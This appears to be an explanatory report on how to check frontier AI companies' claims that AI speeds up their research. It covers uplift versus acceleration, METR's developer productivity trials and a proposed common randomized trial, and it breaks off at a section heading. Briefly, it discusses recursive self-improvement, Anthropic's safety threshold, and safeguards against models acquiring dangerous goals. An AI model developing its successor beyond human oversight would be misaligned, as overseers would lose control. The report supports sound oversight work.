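# Shared reference tasks and outside trials for checking AI companies' claims of faster research

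## What companies claim about AI speeding up their research, and why a common measure is wanted

AI research and development (AI R&D) means creating and improving AI systems, from ideas and code to training runs and the analysis of results. Frontier companies, which build the most capable models, now do much of this work with help from those models. Their staff use coding agents, programs built around a language model that can write code, run it, read the errors and try again without a person typing each step.

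During 2026 several of these companies published figures on how far this has gone. Outsiders care about the figures mainly because of a possible feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI, which may then speed up the next round even more. The end point of that process, where an AI system develops its own successor with no human involvement, is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have reached it. Anyone who wants to know how near they are has to start from what they choose to publish, and each company decides for itself what to count. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the evidence as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

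### Three claims

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a prototype "R&D Automation Index" in September 2026. The headline, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports it, is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" has a specific meaning here. Anthropic borrowed a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, with levels running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working with no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", meaning that it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads": it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic worked out the shares by examining internal records, including Slack messages, and found no area at AL5. More than 90% of the work sits at AL3 or AL4 together.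 (Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, has Claude collaborating on about 90% of staff's work, which a reader could easily take as a figure separate from the 26%. On Mint's account it includes the 26%.)

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that by its own measurements it had reached the goal it set the previous autumn of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can handle clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

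Google's figure, the share of its new code that AI writes, is the simplest of the three. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 50%, citing Google's parent company, Alphabet. Figures like this go out of date within months, and the present share is probably higher.

Anthropic's 26% and Google's 50% measure different things, so they don't show that Google is further along. Anthropic also has a share-of-code figure, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company's 80% and 26% figures, from a few months apart, are consistent because a model can write most of the code while people still direct most of the work. Even the two companies' code figures are hard to compare. Google's covers all the new code at a company that also runs a search engine and an advertising business, so much of it has nothing to do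 with AI R&D.

OpenAI's intern fits on neither scale. Its definition concerns what a system *can* do, so a company could in principle meet it while hardly using the system, whereas Anthropic's index covers work that staff and models did. OpenAI also reports that, over the last six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a human 4–8 hours involved at least one human intervention. Whether such a task would count as "leads" or "collaborates" on Anthropic's scale presumably depends on the size of the intervention and who does the grading.

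A shared vocabulary is of limited help in comparing companies' claims. OpenAI also used Epoch AI's list of the phases of AI R&D (deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing, communicating) to classify its agents' work. But it sorted tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, while Anthropic graded pieces of work by how much of each the AI did. OpenAI found that high-level planning remains a minimal fraction of its agents' output. That is weak evidence about who does the planning, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out.

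### Uplift and acceleration

None of the three headline figures measures speed. The figure that looks most like a speed is further down OpenAI's page, where the company reports that, as of mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so the figure measures effort, not whether the agent did anything useful in that time.

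*Uplift* is how many times faster or more productive people are on a task with AI than without it. *Acceleration* is how many times faster a company's overall AI progress is than a stated baseline, either an earlier rate or the rate without AI. A company can have high uplift on some tasks but only modest acceleration.

A project might need 100 hours of work without AI, with 60 hours of coding and 40 hours of choosing the question, reviewing, discussing and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding three times faster, the coding takes 20 hours, the other work still takes 40, and the total falls to 60. The uplift is 3x on coding and 100/60, or about 1.67x, on the whole project.

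The general rule is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first used for programs only part of which can run in parallel. If a fraction $p$ of the original time speeds up by a factor $s$, the overall gain is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

With $p = 0.6$, coding has to become six times faster for the whole project to go twice as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40 hours would remain.

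A staff survey can get the wrong answer from the same numbers. If a company averages its people's speedups weighted by how they spent their time *before* AI, with 60% at 3x and 40% at 1x, it gets 2.2x, which is too high. Weighting by how they spend their time *now*, with 20 of 60 hours on coding, gives the correct figure of 1.67x. A survey that doesn't specify the weights can be off by about a third even if every respondent answers accurately.

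Waiting for computing power can shrink the gain further, since an experiment that needs a day on the company's chips takes that day no matter how quickly someone wrote its code. If the 100 hours of work came with 50 hours of waiting, and nobody could do anything else on the project meanwhile, the elapsed time would fall from 150 hours to 110, a gain of 1.36x.

The companies know this. The Next Web reports that Anthropic calls its own situation a textbook case of Amdahl's law, because human review has become the constraint as Claude produces more code. If the extra code in the example added ten hours of review, the gain would drop from 1.67x to 1.43x. OpenAI warns that the overall pace of progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics", that the least automatable tasks will take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks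 shrink. It also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and that its available computing power has grown significantly since 2025. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that record came from agents and how much from the added computing power.

Uplift and acceleration figures that a company or its staff produce have a further weakness. People judge their own speed with AI poorly, a problem that METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, raised with Anthropic in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. People also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and counting those at full value inflates the result. This second problem comes up in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research about Anthropic's report that its Claude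 Mythos model had made staff about four times as productive. The post's author doubts the figure and writes that an uplift much higher than expected would substantially shorten their forecast of when very capable AI arrives. The author also guesses that some people at Anthropic would lengthen their own forecasts if the uplift turned out significantly lower than they expect. Better measurement could therefore move forecasts in either direction, and the author thinks it is "hard but doable".

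### What hangs on the figure

Anthropic has tied part of its safety policy to acceleration. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. It has a threshold for automated R&D, which Anthropic will consider met in either of two cases. One is that its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and this is where the measurement comes in. Two conditions have to hold:

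- Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. The comparison is both with the rate it would expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations, in each case without significant AI contributions to AI R&D.
- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity.

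The wording in version 3.0, from February 2026, was looser and referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In its notes on the April revision, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that people could read this as doubling either the rate of progress in capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and said that it meant the former. The current text gives an example in which computing power grows 3x and algorithms become 3x more efficient in a normal year, for a 9x "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives about 81x (9 × 9) rather than 18x because the gains multiply. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity is different, "since doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress".

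In the terms used above, the threshold is about acceleration, but most of what staff can report from their own work is uplift. Anthropic could truthfully announce that its researchers had become twice as productive and still be well short of the threshold. The size of the gap matters because METR has estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, as The Indian Express reported in November 2026.

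For models that cross this threshold, Anthropic recommends that any frontier developer make a strong argument that its model weights (the files that hold a trained model) are safe even from thieves backed by a leading state, that its own insiders could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have not picked up dangerous goals in training. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development work, and published risk reports reviewed by an outside party.

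Regulation may soon depend on how companies measure their research speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". OpenAI wants a requirement that companies publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. A legal speed limit is hard to enforce if each company measures its speed in its own way. Anthropic's definition would not transfer neatly to other companies, because it measures a company against its own past. Two developers advancing at the same pace today could fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one used to be slower.

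### A common trial, a common set of tasks, or an audit

One response is for an independent evaluator to run the same measurement inside every company, since public tests don't measure the speedup. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks reveal a lot about what models can do but cannot show how much they speed up AI development, for which the company wants direct evidence from within companies. Chan and colleagues are similarly doubtful, because current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and leave out tasks like coming up with research ideas and choosing between them. They also find it unclear how far high scores turn into productivity once people have to fit the tools into real work.

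The common measurement could be a trial with people. The evaluator would give staff at each company comparable tasks and randomly assign each task to be done with the current AI or, as the control arm, with an older AI or none. The uplift is the ratio of the completion times in the two arms, and if every company follows identical rules, their ratios might be comparable. Both arms would use the same computing power in the same months, so a trial would also avoid a problem with OpenAI's record number of experiments, which could reflect added computing power rather than AI.

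The evaluator could instead use a common set of *reference tasks*, which are research or engineering tasks with fixed scoring that every company's AI attempts in the same form. Skilled people first do the tasks without AI, and their times or scores serve as a human baseline. This takes less of the staff's time, since no employee has to give up AI for an afternoon, and the evaluator can repeat it with each new model. But it measures the AI alone, and uplift depends on what people manage to do with the AI. Chan and colleagues include both approaches in their list of metrics that companies should track. They rate AI R&D evaluations as among the most straightforward, and randomized comparisons of people with and without AI as needing significantly more effort.

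Either form could be used for *calibration*, the use of an independent measurement to correct a self-reported figure. In an invented example, staff at company A report an uplift of 4x and a trial finds 1.5x, while staff at company B report 2x and the same trial finds 1.8x. The trial reverses the ranking. An outsider might also use it to roughly correct the figure from A's next survey, multiplying it by 1.5/4, or 0.375. That correction works only while A's staff overestimate by the same factor, and there is no particular reason to expect this when the model, the tools and the work are all changing.

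The rival approach is an audit of internal data. An outsider examines the company's existing training records, model scores over time, staff surveys and logs of agents at work, instead of setting tasks. Anthropic has moved in this direction with its plan for *embedded evaluators*, outside evaluators who work within the company with access comparable to that of its employees, and Amodei writes that it has begun working with them. An audit covers the company's real research, which standard tasks may not resemble, and it can address acceleration directly. But the data are not uniform, because the auditor has to rely on whatever each company recorded, using that company's definitions, so figures such as 26% and 50% would still be hard to compare.

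OpenAI says it published its methods partly to help the field "move toward shared standards of measurement". No evaluator appears to have published results from running the same uplift trial inside several frontier companies. The parts of such a programme exist separately, as trials outside the frontier companies, task suites with human baselines, and outside reviews of one company at a time.

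## METR's randomized trial of software developers and why its successor gave unreliable data

The closest thing to a ready-made common trial took place outside the AI companies. METR recruited 16 developers who maintain open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse) and timed them on 246 tasks, some with AI and some without (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). An evaluator who wanted to run one trial in several companies would probably start from this design. METR tried to repeat the trial from August 2025, but problems that would matter for any such plan made the data unreliable.

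### The 2025 trial

The first trial ran from February to June 2025. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects were large and old, with more than a million lines of code and about ten years of history. Each developer followed the same steps:

1. The developer listed real work that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split anything likely to take more than two hours.
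2. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without.
3. A simulated coin flip then put the task in one of two groups. In the "AI allowed" group the developer could use any AI tool, or none if none seemed useful. In the "AI disallowed" group, the control arm, generative AI was off limits.
4. The developer did the tasks in any order, usually while recording the screen, and sent each finished change to the project for its normal review.
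5. After making any changes the reviewer wanted, the developer reported the time spent before and after review.

Developers defined each task before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Earlier field studies counted lines of code or code changes, which can rise simply because AI writes longer code or people split the same work into smaller pieces. METR paid developers $150 an hour because a bonus per task would have rewarded them for splitting tasks or lowering their standards.

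The quantity of interest is the percentage change in time:

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

Dividing one raw average by the other gives 34% more time with AI. That is too high, because the tasks that landed in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that adjusts for difficulty:

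$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI}_i + \delta \log \widehat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the time that task $i$ took, $\text{AI}_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and $\widehat{T}_i$ is the forecast of the time without AI. The forecasts came before the coin flip, so the flip could not have influenced them. The estimated effect of AI on task time is $e^{\beta} - 1$, which was a 19% increase. That is an uplift of 1/1.19, or about 0.84x.

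The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off: 34 economists predicted a cut of 39%, and 54 machine learning specialists predicted a cut of 38%.

The slowdown held up under most of the relevant checks. It was 25% using times from the screen recordings and 24% using self-reported times for the same tasks. Developers had used AI on only 3 of the 54 recorded tasks where it wasn't allowed. Among developers who finished everything they had committed to, the slowdown was 21%.

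Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers already knew their code extremely well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked the maintainers' unwritten knowledge of them. Its output was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor, the AI code editor most of them used. The developers also overestimated how much AI helped, which may have led them to keep using it where it slowed them down.

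The trial is now dated, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that better models might soon speed up the same people on the same projects. The gap between belief and measurement will probably stay relevant for longer. The developers believed AI gave them an uplift of 1.25x, but the trial measured 0.84x, which gives a correction factor for calibration of 0.84/1.25, or about 0.67. Applying it to the fourfold gain that Anthropic reported for its staff would give about 2.7x.

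The 2.7x factor is unreliable, though. It comes from 16 people using old tools on unusual projects, and as of May 2026, METR (2026) knew of no other study that had both surveyed and timed the same people on the same measure.

The trial needed little access and raised few confidentiality problems, because the code was public and METR could release the data. Inside an AI company, the screen recordings that exposed the cheating would also show unreleased models and research plans, so the evaluator would have to do without them or agree on strict terms for their use. The work also differed from AI research. Developers maintained mature software in tasks of two hours or less, and the trial left out design discussions and reviewing other people's code.

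### The second trial

For the second trial METR brought back 10 of the original developers and recruited 47 new ones, whose projects were more varied and included smaller and younger ones. Together they contributed more than 800 tasks. On 24 February 2026 Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, announced that they considered the data "an unreliable signal of the current productivity effect of AI tools". They published the estimates anyway:

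| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

(The uplift column is simple arithmetic on the first. METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" means 18% *less* time, which is easy to get backwards.)

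Both newer intervals include zero, so neither group's data alone rules out that AI made no difference. The returning developers also can't be compared directly with the 2025 group, because six of the original 16 are missing and the ten who came back were willing to work without AI on half their tasks.

People have misread these numbers in both directions. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complains about posts that present the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a literature review, calls the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", although it moved from 19% slower to 18% faster. METR writes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the new data suggest recent models speed developers up materially, and that the trial method is "now unreliable".

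### Which way each problem pushed the estimate

More developers than before told METR that they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even when they could choose the tasks and METR paid for their time. One participant in the first trial had already said in 2025 that they were unlikely to take part in another for this reason. The developers who decline are presumably those who expect to gain most from AI, so the measured speedup comes out too low.

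**Withheld tasks.** Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Withholding such tasks also biases the measured speedup downwards if developers can tell which tasks AI helps with. The 2025 data suggest that they can to some extent. Developers were wrong about AI's average effect but better at ranking tasks by how much it would help, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they forecast the largest gains.

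METR (2026) argues that the damage is limited because the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. That isn't very reassuring, since a few tasks can carry most of the gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours with or without AI, and the other two take two hours with AI and 20 without. All ten take 56 hours by hand and 20 with AI, an uplift of 2.8x. If the developer withholds those two, the trial measures an uplift of exactly 1x. (The 2025 regression works with logarithms, which give less weight to the extreme tasks, but it would still put the full set at about 1.6x.)

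METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Lower pay makes it easier to turn down an unpleasant condition, which adds to the same downward bias. METR believes rising expectations of AI are the main cause of the refusals, but the pay cut and the better tools arrived together, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

Some developers were less likely to complete a task when it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of their AI-disallowed tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the control group's completion times are too short, and the trial underestimates how much AI helps.

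**Parallel agents.** Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and they found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken. The resulting error could go in either direction, depending on which time they recorded. For example, a bug might take 40 minutes to fix by hand, while an agent takes an hour but needs only ten minutes of the developer's attention. Logging the full hour gives an uplift of 0.67x, and logging ten minutes gives 4x.

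Another problem has the opposite effect. Some developers said that with agents they took on different kinds of work, choosing tasks that suited the AI, so the time saved may overstate the value gained. METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound on the real effect, which is reasonable for speed on the tasks people wanted to do, but less clearly right for the value of what they produced. In the example, a developer who would never have spent 20 hours on each of those tasks has gained something from AI, but less than 36 hours' worth of work.

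### The same trial inside an AI company

An employer could remove much of the selection bias by putting a random sample of its engineers into the trial and having the evaluator draw tasks from the company's own task list before anyone knew which tasks would allow AI. Refusals and withheld tasks would mostly disappear, as would the effect of the pay rate, because staff are on a salary. Fewer tasks would go unfinished, although a manager can't easily stop someone from leaving the tasks without AI until last.

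The control arm would also be a worse baseline. At a company where AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the research work, as Anthropic reports of itself, working without AI is artificial, and staff may not have done it for a year. Becker and colleagues raised the possibility in 2025 that people's unaided skills fade as they rely on AI, so that a measured speedup comes partly from worse performance without it. If Claude wrote most of a codebase, an engineer changing it by hand may also know it much less well than the 2025 maintainers knew theirs. Both effects would make the uplift look larger than the gain over how the same people used to work, the opposite of the bias in METR's second trial.

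Drawing tasks from the company's list has a similar drawback, because AI has already influenced what is on the list. A survey by Anthropic found that staff would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. If such a task is assigned to the control arm, someone spends days on a job that nobody would have started without AI, and the trial counts all of those days as time that AI saves. A trial could ask managers beforehand which tasks they would have wanted done anyway. This would still rely on judgment, but at least the judgment would be about the task and not about how fast someone does it.

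Parallel agents would make it harder to time tasks at AI companies than among open-source developers. OpenAI's research organisation runs more than three agent-workdays for each human workday, so timing each task separately would mean little there. Timing larger projects, or a person's whole week, would help.

A company may refuse a trial because of the working time it would lose. If the uplift were 4x, a task that takes one day with AI would take four without it, so 100 such tasks in the control arm would add 300 working days. This loss grows with the uplift, and comparing companies with any precision would need far more tasks than METR collected.

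"AI allowed" would also mean different things at different companies. Domenic Denicola, who took part in the 2025 trial and worked on Google's Chrome browser, writes that company policy limited him to Google's AI tools in his day job. Each company would thus be testing its own tools with its own staff. This would be enough to check a company's claim about itself, but a difference between two companies' results could come from the model, the surrounding software or the people.

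### What METR tried next

Alongside the February estimates, METR listed six possible replacements. Three would still compare work done with AI to work done without it. Short, intensive experiments at higher pay might persuade more people to comply. Randomly assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout, instead of randomizing by task, would remove the incentive to withhold tasks, but more developers would refuse and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. METR could also give developers a fixed task, with or without AI, instead of letting them choose their own. The other three were observational data, better questionnaires and tests of agents working alone.

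A week before that announcement, METR (2026) had tested an easier substitute that needs no control arm. A researcher had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task. Dividing these estimates by the time the staff had actually spent gave time savings of roughly 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person.

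The researcher regards these as soft upper bounds. The model's time estimates were checked against only 34 human estimates and were usually too long, and transcripts leave out the work people do without AI. The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average, which suggests that a trial timing one task at a time may miss part of the gain. A company could run the same analysis on its own logs during normal work, but this would replace staff guesses with a model's guesses.

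METR's May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers separated speed (how much longer the same tasks would take without AI) from value (how much more useful work the person produces). The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value. METR's own staff gave the lowest value figures of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 result. METR recommends asking people, preferably managers, about value, and wants the survey repeated inside the major AI companies with one consistent method. This would make the self-reported figures comparable but would not stop respondents from overestimating.

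Economists can also do without a control arm by using late adopters as the comparison. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, comparing changes in firms that had adopted with changes in firms that had not yet. Coding productivity rose, but output rose by less, and with agents the reason was a bottleneck in code review. The method needs late adopters, and there are none among the frontier AI companies. A single company could instead stagger its teams' access to a new model, which would be close to a trial if it chose the order at random.

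METR's most developed redesign keeps the randomization but drops the comparison with working without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from 30 November that METR labels an unpolished research note, had every participant speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It randomly assigned each participant to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models, for eight hours of active human time. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of about 1.8x.

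The pilot avoids most of the earlier problems. Participants don't have to work without AI, and they can't hold back tasks because the evaluator sets them. Counting only active human time also removes the ambiguity about hours when an agent runs alone, as long as people record their attention honestly. The task is closer to AI R&D than fixing bugs in open-source projects is, but it is only one task. The pilot's 1.8x is also the gain from one model to a later one, whereas Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain over having no AI. Using the pilot to correct the staff's figure would also require measuring what Opus 4.6 adds over no AI, which again requires people who will work without AI.

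## How one trial could be run the same way in every company

METR's pilot on a single script suggests that an evaluator can set the work and still let everyone in the trial keep some form of AI. Comparing companies would require running such a trial inside each one under the same rules. The closest published proposal is "AI R&D Performance RCTs" (randomized controlled trials), one of 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues put forward, mainly for companies to track.

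### The nearest published proposal

Three kinds of team attempt the same AI R&D tasks: people without AI, AI without people, and people working with AI. Whoever runs the comparison sets the rules of cooperation in advance, such as whether a person may redirect the AI or take over part of a task, and then measures how well each group performs and how far apart the groups are. If AI does best alone, companies could probably automate more of the work. If the mixed teams do best, people still contribute something, but what an outsider can conclude from that depends on the rules. The result is evidence that supervision improves the output if the person mainly supervised, but not if the person and the AI split the work and never interacted.

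Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of this metric as "moderate". Skilled participants are expensive, someone has to design the rules of cooperation, and the groups need matching tasks. Adding the AI-only group costs very little where human results already exist.

They also list limits that would apply to any such trial. Test tasks leave out much of what makes research hard, including unclear goals and coordination between projects, and the results change with the harness and other details of the set-up. People's performance is harder to reproduce than an AI's, so one year's trial is hard to compare with the next. The size of the gap depends on how skilled the participants are. It also depends on the choice of tasks, because long, vague problems favour mixed teams and well-defined ones favour AI working alone.

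Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of the results as low to moderate. Either outcome could embarrass a company. If mixed teams easily beat AI alone, marketing claims about agents look weaker, and if AI alone wins, the public may worry about jobs or runaway acceleration. For some more revealing metrics, such as how a company divides its computing power, they suggest confidential reporting to governments. The trials are not among those metrics, so publishing the results seems compatible with the proposal.

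The proposal does not include a common evaluator. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between companies could mislead without standard protocols, and that companies might understate their automation for fear of government intervention. They propose that outside organisations corroborate the results or collect the data under a standard protocol, but their example is a staff survey. In 2026, IFP, a Washington think tank, made 23 recommendations on automated AI R&D, including publishing measures of it and placing government staff inside the companies, but it did not recommend a common trial.

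No published proposal appears to call for one evaluator to run identical trials inside several companies. The design below combines elements of published work, some of which conflict, so several of its choices are debatable.

### The protocol in outline

The design assumes that every company has agreed to take part. This is a large assumption because outside evaluations typically happen when companies opt in or pay for them, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes. All the companies run the trial in the same weeks, so that none benefits from a tool released between one company's trial and another's.

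1. The evaluator publicly registers the design. It then asks staff at every company the same survey question about how much AI speeds them up.
2. At each company, the evaluator draws a random sample from the full list of research scientists and engineers, with set shares for seniority and for experience with AI tools.
3. Everyone works on tasks from one private library. Each task is a piece of AI R&D lasting up to eight hours, and it comes with its own code, data and computing budget.
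4. For each person and task, a simulated coin flip picks one of two arms. In the current-AI arm, the person uses whatever AI the company's staff normally use, including unreleased models. In the control arm, the person uses one frozen older model, identical at every company. A small separate batch of tasks has a control arm with no AI at all.
5. The company's AI also attempts every task alone, which completes the three-way comparison that Chan and colleagues propose.
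6. Software logs each person's active time. Graders who don't know which arm a piece of work came from decide whether it meets the required standard.
7. The evaluator publishes a result for each company and repeats the trial six months later.

Participants are drawn at random from the staff list because volunteers would bring back the selection bias that spoiled METR's second trial. Random sampling doesn't make the companies' staffs alike, so the fixed shares in step 2 let the evaluator compare senior staff at one company with senior staff at another.

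Having the evaluator supply the tasks also guards against selection bias. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI's effect on human performance. Some favoured shared task libraries, to which several organisations would contribute, because of the "huge economies of scale". AI companies could contribute tasks too, but their own staff might recognise some, so the evaluator should repeat each company's analysis without the tasks it contributed. Paskov and colleagues warn that standard libraries may draw researchers towards what is easy to measure. The tasks also produce nothing the company needs, so it loses all the time its staff spend on them.

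Cheating is the other practical worry. One interviewee expected it to be much more common than in drug trials, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug. The interviewees' remedies included restricted laptops, blocked websites, and an amnesty after the trial for participants who admit to breaking the rules. Staff who work together may also share tips about the tasks, so the evaluator would have to stagger the sessions or keep the groups apart.

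### What the control arm may use

The case for a control arm without AI is that the companies' claims compare work with AI to work without it. Only a trial that makes the same comparison can directly confirm or correct a figure such as the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported. "No AI" should also mean the same thing in every company and never go out of date.

The meaning of a control group without AI shifts in practice. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete and other aids before AI assistants, so a control group always has some technology. The evaluator would have to specify exactly which search engines, editors and documentation the control group may use. Paskov and colleagues report support for standard bundles of permitted tools. A standard bundle wouldn't stop participants from refusing to work without AI or restore their unaided skills.

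Giving the control arm a frozen older model makes that arm bearable and probably shorter. It also gives every company the same fixed baseline. If the control arm had whatever AI tools were normal at the time, it would improve along with the treatment arm, and the trial could show a steady uplift while both arms became much faster. One interviewee compared this to the story of the boiling frog.

METR's pilot used Opus 4.6 as the frozen model, but Anthropic's staff already know that model's habits and would probably work faster with it than OpenAI's staff. That would speed up Anthropic's control arm and make its uplift look smaller. Rival companies may also not want their staff to send work to Anthropic. An open-weight model from a developer outside the trial would avoid both problems, provided that everyone gets some practice with it first. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's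 files, so every company could also keep using the same version. Another interviewee described a model that began refusing more requests after an update, when the earlier version was no longer available.

The main weakness, as in METR's pilot, is that the result leaves out what the older model itself adds. If $L$ is the frozen model's gain over no AI, then

$$U_{\text{over no AI}} = U_{\text{over frozen model}} \times L$$

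Suppose company A gains 1.3x over the frozen model and company B gains 1.6x. If $L$, the frozen model's own gain over no AI, is 1.5, their gains over no AI are 1.95x and 2.4x. B is ahead by a factor of about 1.23 on both measures, so the evaluator can rank the companies without knowing $L$, as long as it is the same at both. But $L$ may be higher at a company whose staff are unusually good at working with weak models, and the trial would then understate that company's total gain.

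After a few years, working with the frozen model may feel almost as bad as working without AI, and the refusals will return. The evaluator can then choose a newer frozen model and run both for one round to measure the gain between them. METR's 1.8x figure for Fable 5 over Opus 4.6 is a measurement of this kind. Errors build up with each replacement, so the evaluator should replace the model rarely.

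The frozen model is the better main control arm for comparing companies, while the arm without AI is better for checking one company's claim. The protocol can include both because checking a claim takes far fewer tasks than ranking companies, as the calculation below shows.

A company's claim about its research covers its model and the software around it (the harness) together, and so does the current-AI arm. This design therefore doesn't fit one established rule. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that both arms use the same interface, so that the trial measures the AI and not the software around it.

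### Scoring time and quality

As in METR's pilot, the main measure is active human time, and the evaluator also records how long each task took from start to finish. Participants do one task at a time, so the trial misses part of the gain from running agents in parallel.

Active time is a poor measure for tasks that an agent can finish alone. If a task takes eight hours in the control arm and ten minutes of giving instructions to the current AI, the uplift is 48x, but this is weak evidence of how fast the company's research moves. The AI-only attempts in step 5 show which tasks an agent can finish alone. Dropping these tasks would remove the ones where AI helps most, so the evaluator should report the result both with and without them.

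A speedup also means little if the quality of the work falls. Some developers in METR's second trial reported that the quality of their work differed between the arms, for instance in how much documentation or testing they added. The protocol therefore stops timing a task only when the work meets a fixed standard. Open-ended tasks have no obvious finish, so for these the evaluator can use the method of METR's pilot, with the control group's eight-hour result as the standard.

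For work that needs human judgment, the same guidelines call for scoring both arms with one rubric and showing graders the outputs in random order with identifying data removed. They also suggest a minimum agreement between graders, such as an intraclass correlation above 0.70 (at 1, all the variation in scores comes from differences in the work). Graders may still recognise AI-written code from its style, particularly in the batch where the control arm has no AI.

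Some people will run out of time. The analysis should count their unfinished tasks as taking at least eight hours. It should keep those tasks, and any on which people broke the rules, in the arm the coin flip assigned. Removing them would undo the randomization, although the evaluator can run that analysis separately to see how much removing them changes the result.

### Registration and timing

Registration stops the evaluator, or a company that dislikes the result, from changing the question afterwards. The public record should state the main measure, the formula, the number of tasks, the rules for excluding anyone, and the exact version of the frozen model. It should also include the staff survey question and the date by which the evaluator will publish, whatever the result. The evaluator can't post the tasks, because staff could practise them and companies could train models on them.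 It could post a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from the task files. If anyone altered the files, the code would no longer match.

Each company should also keep to one version of its own AI throughout the trial. If it switches to a better model halfway through, the result will combine the effects of both.

Running the trial every six months is a compromise. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a post by the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) that METR (2026) also published, calls for trials ideally every six months. It also explains that rigorous trials can take many weeks, while companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. A fixed schedule works better than trying to test each model before launch, but the results will often be out of date. The whole reported rise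 in Anthropic's R&D Automation Index took place within six months, so a trial at each end would have missed everything in between.

Running the trial in several companies at once would also need many trained people. The post names a shortage of talent, especially for operations, as the main barrier to more trials, ahead of cost.

### How many tasks it takes

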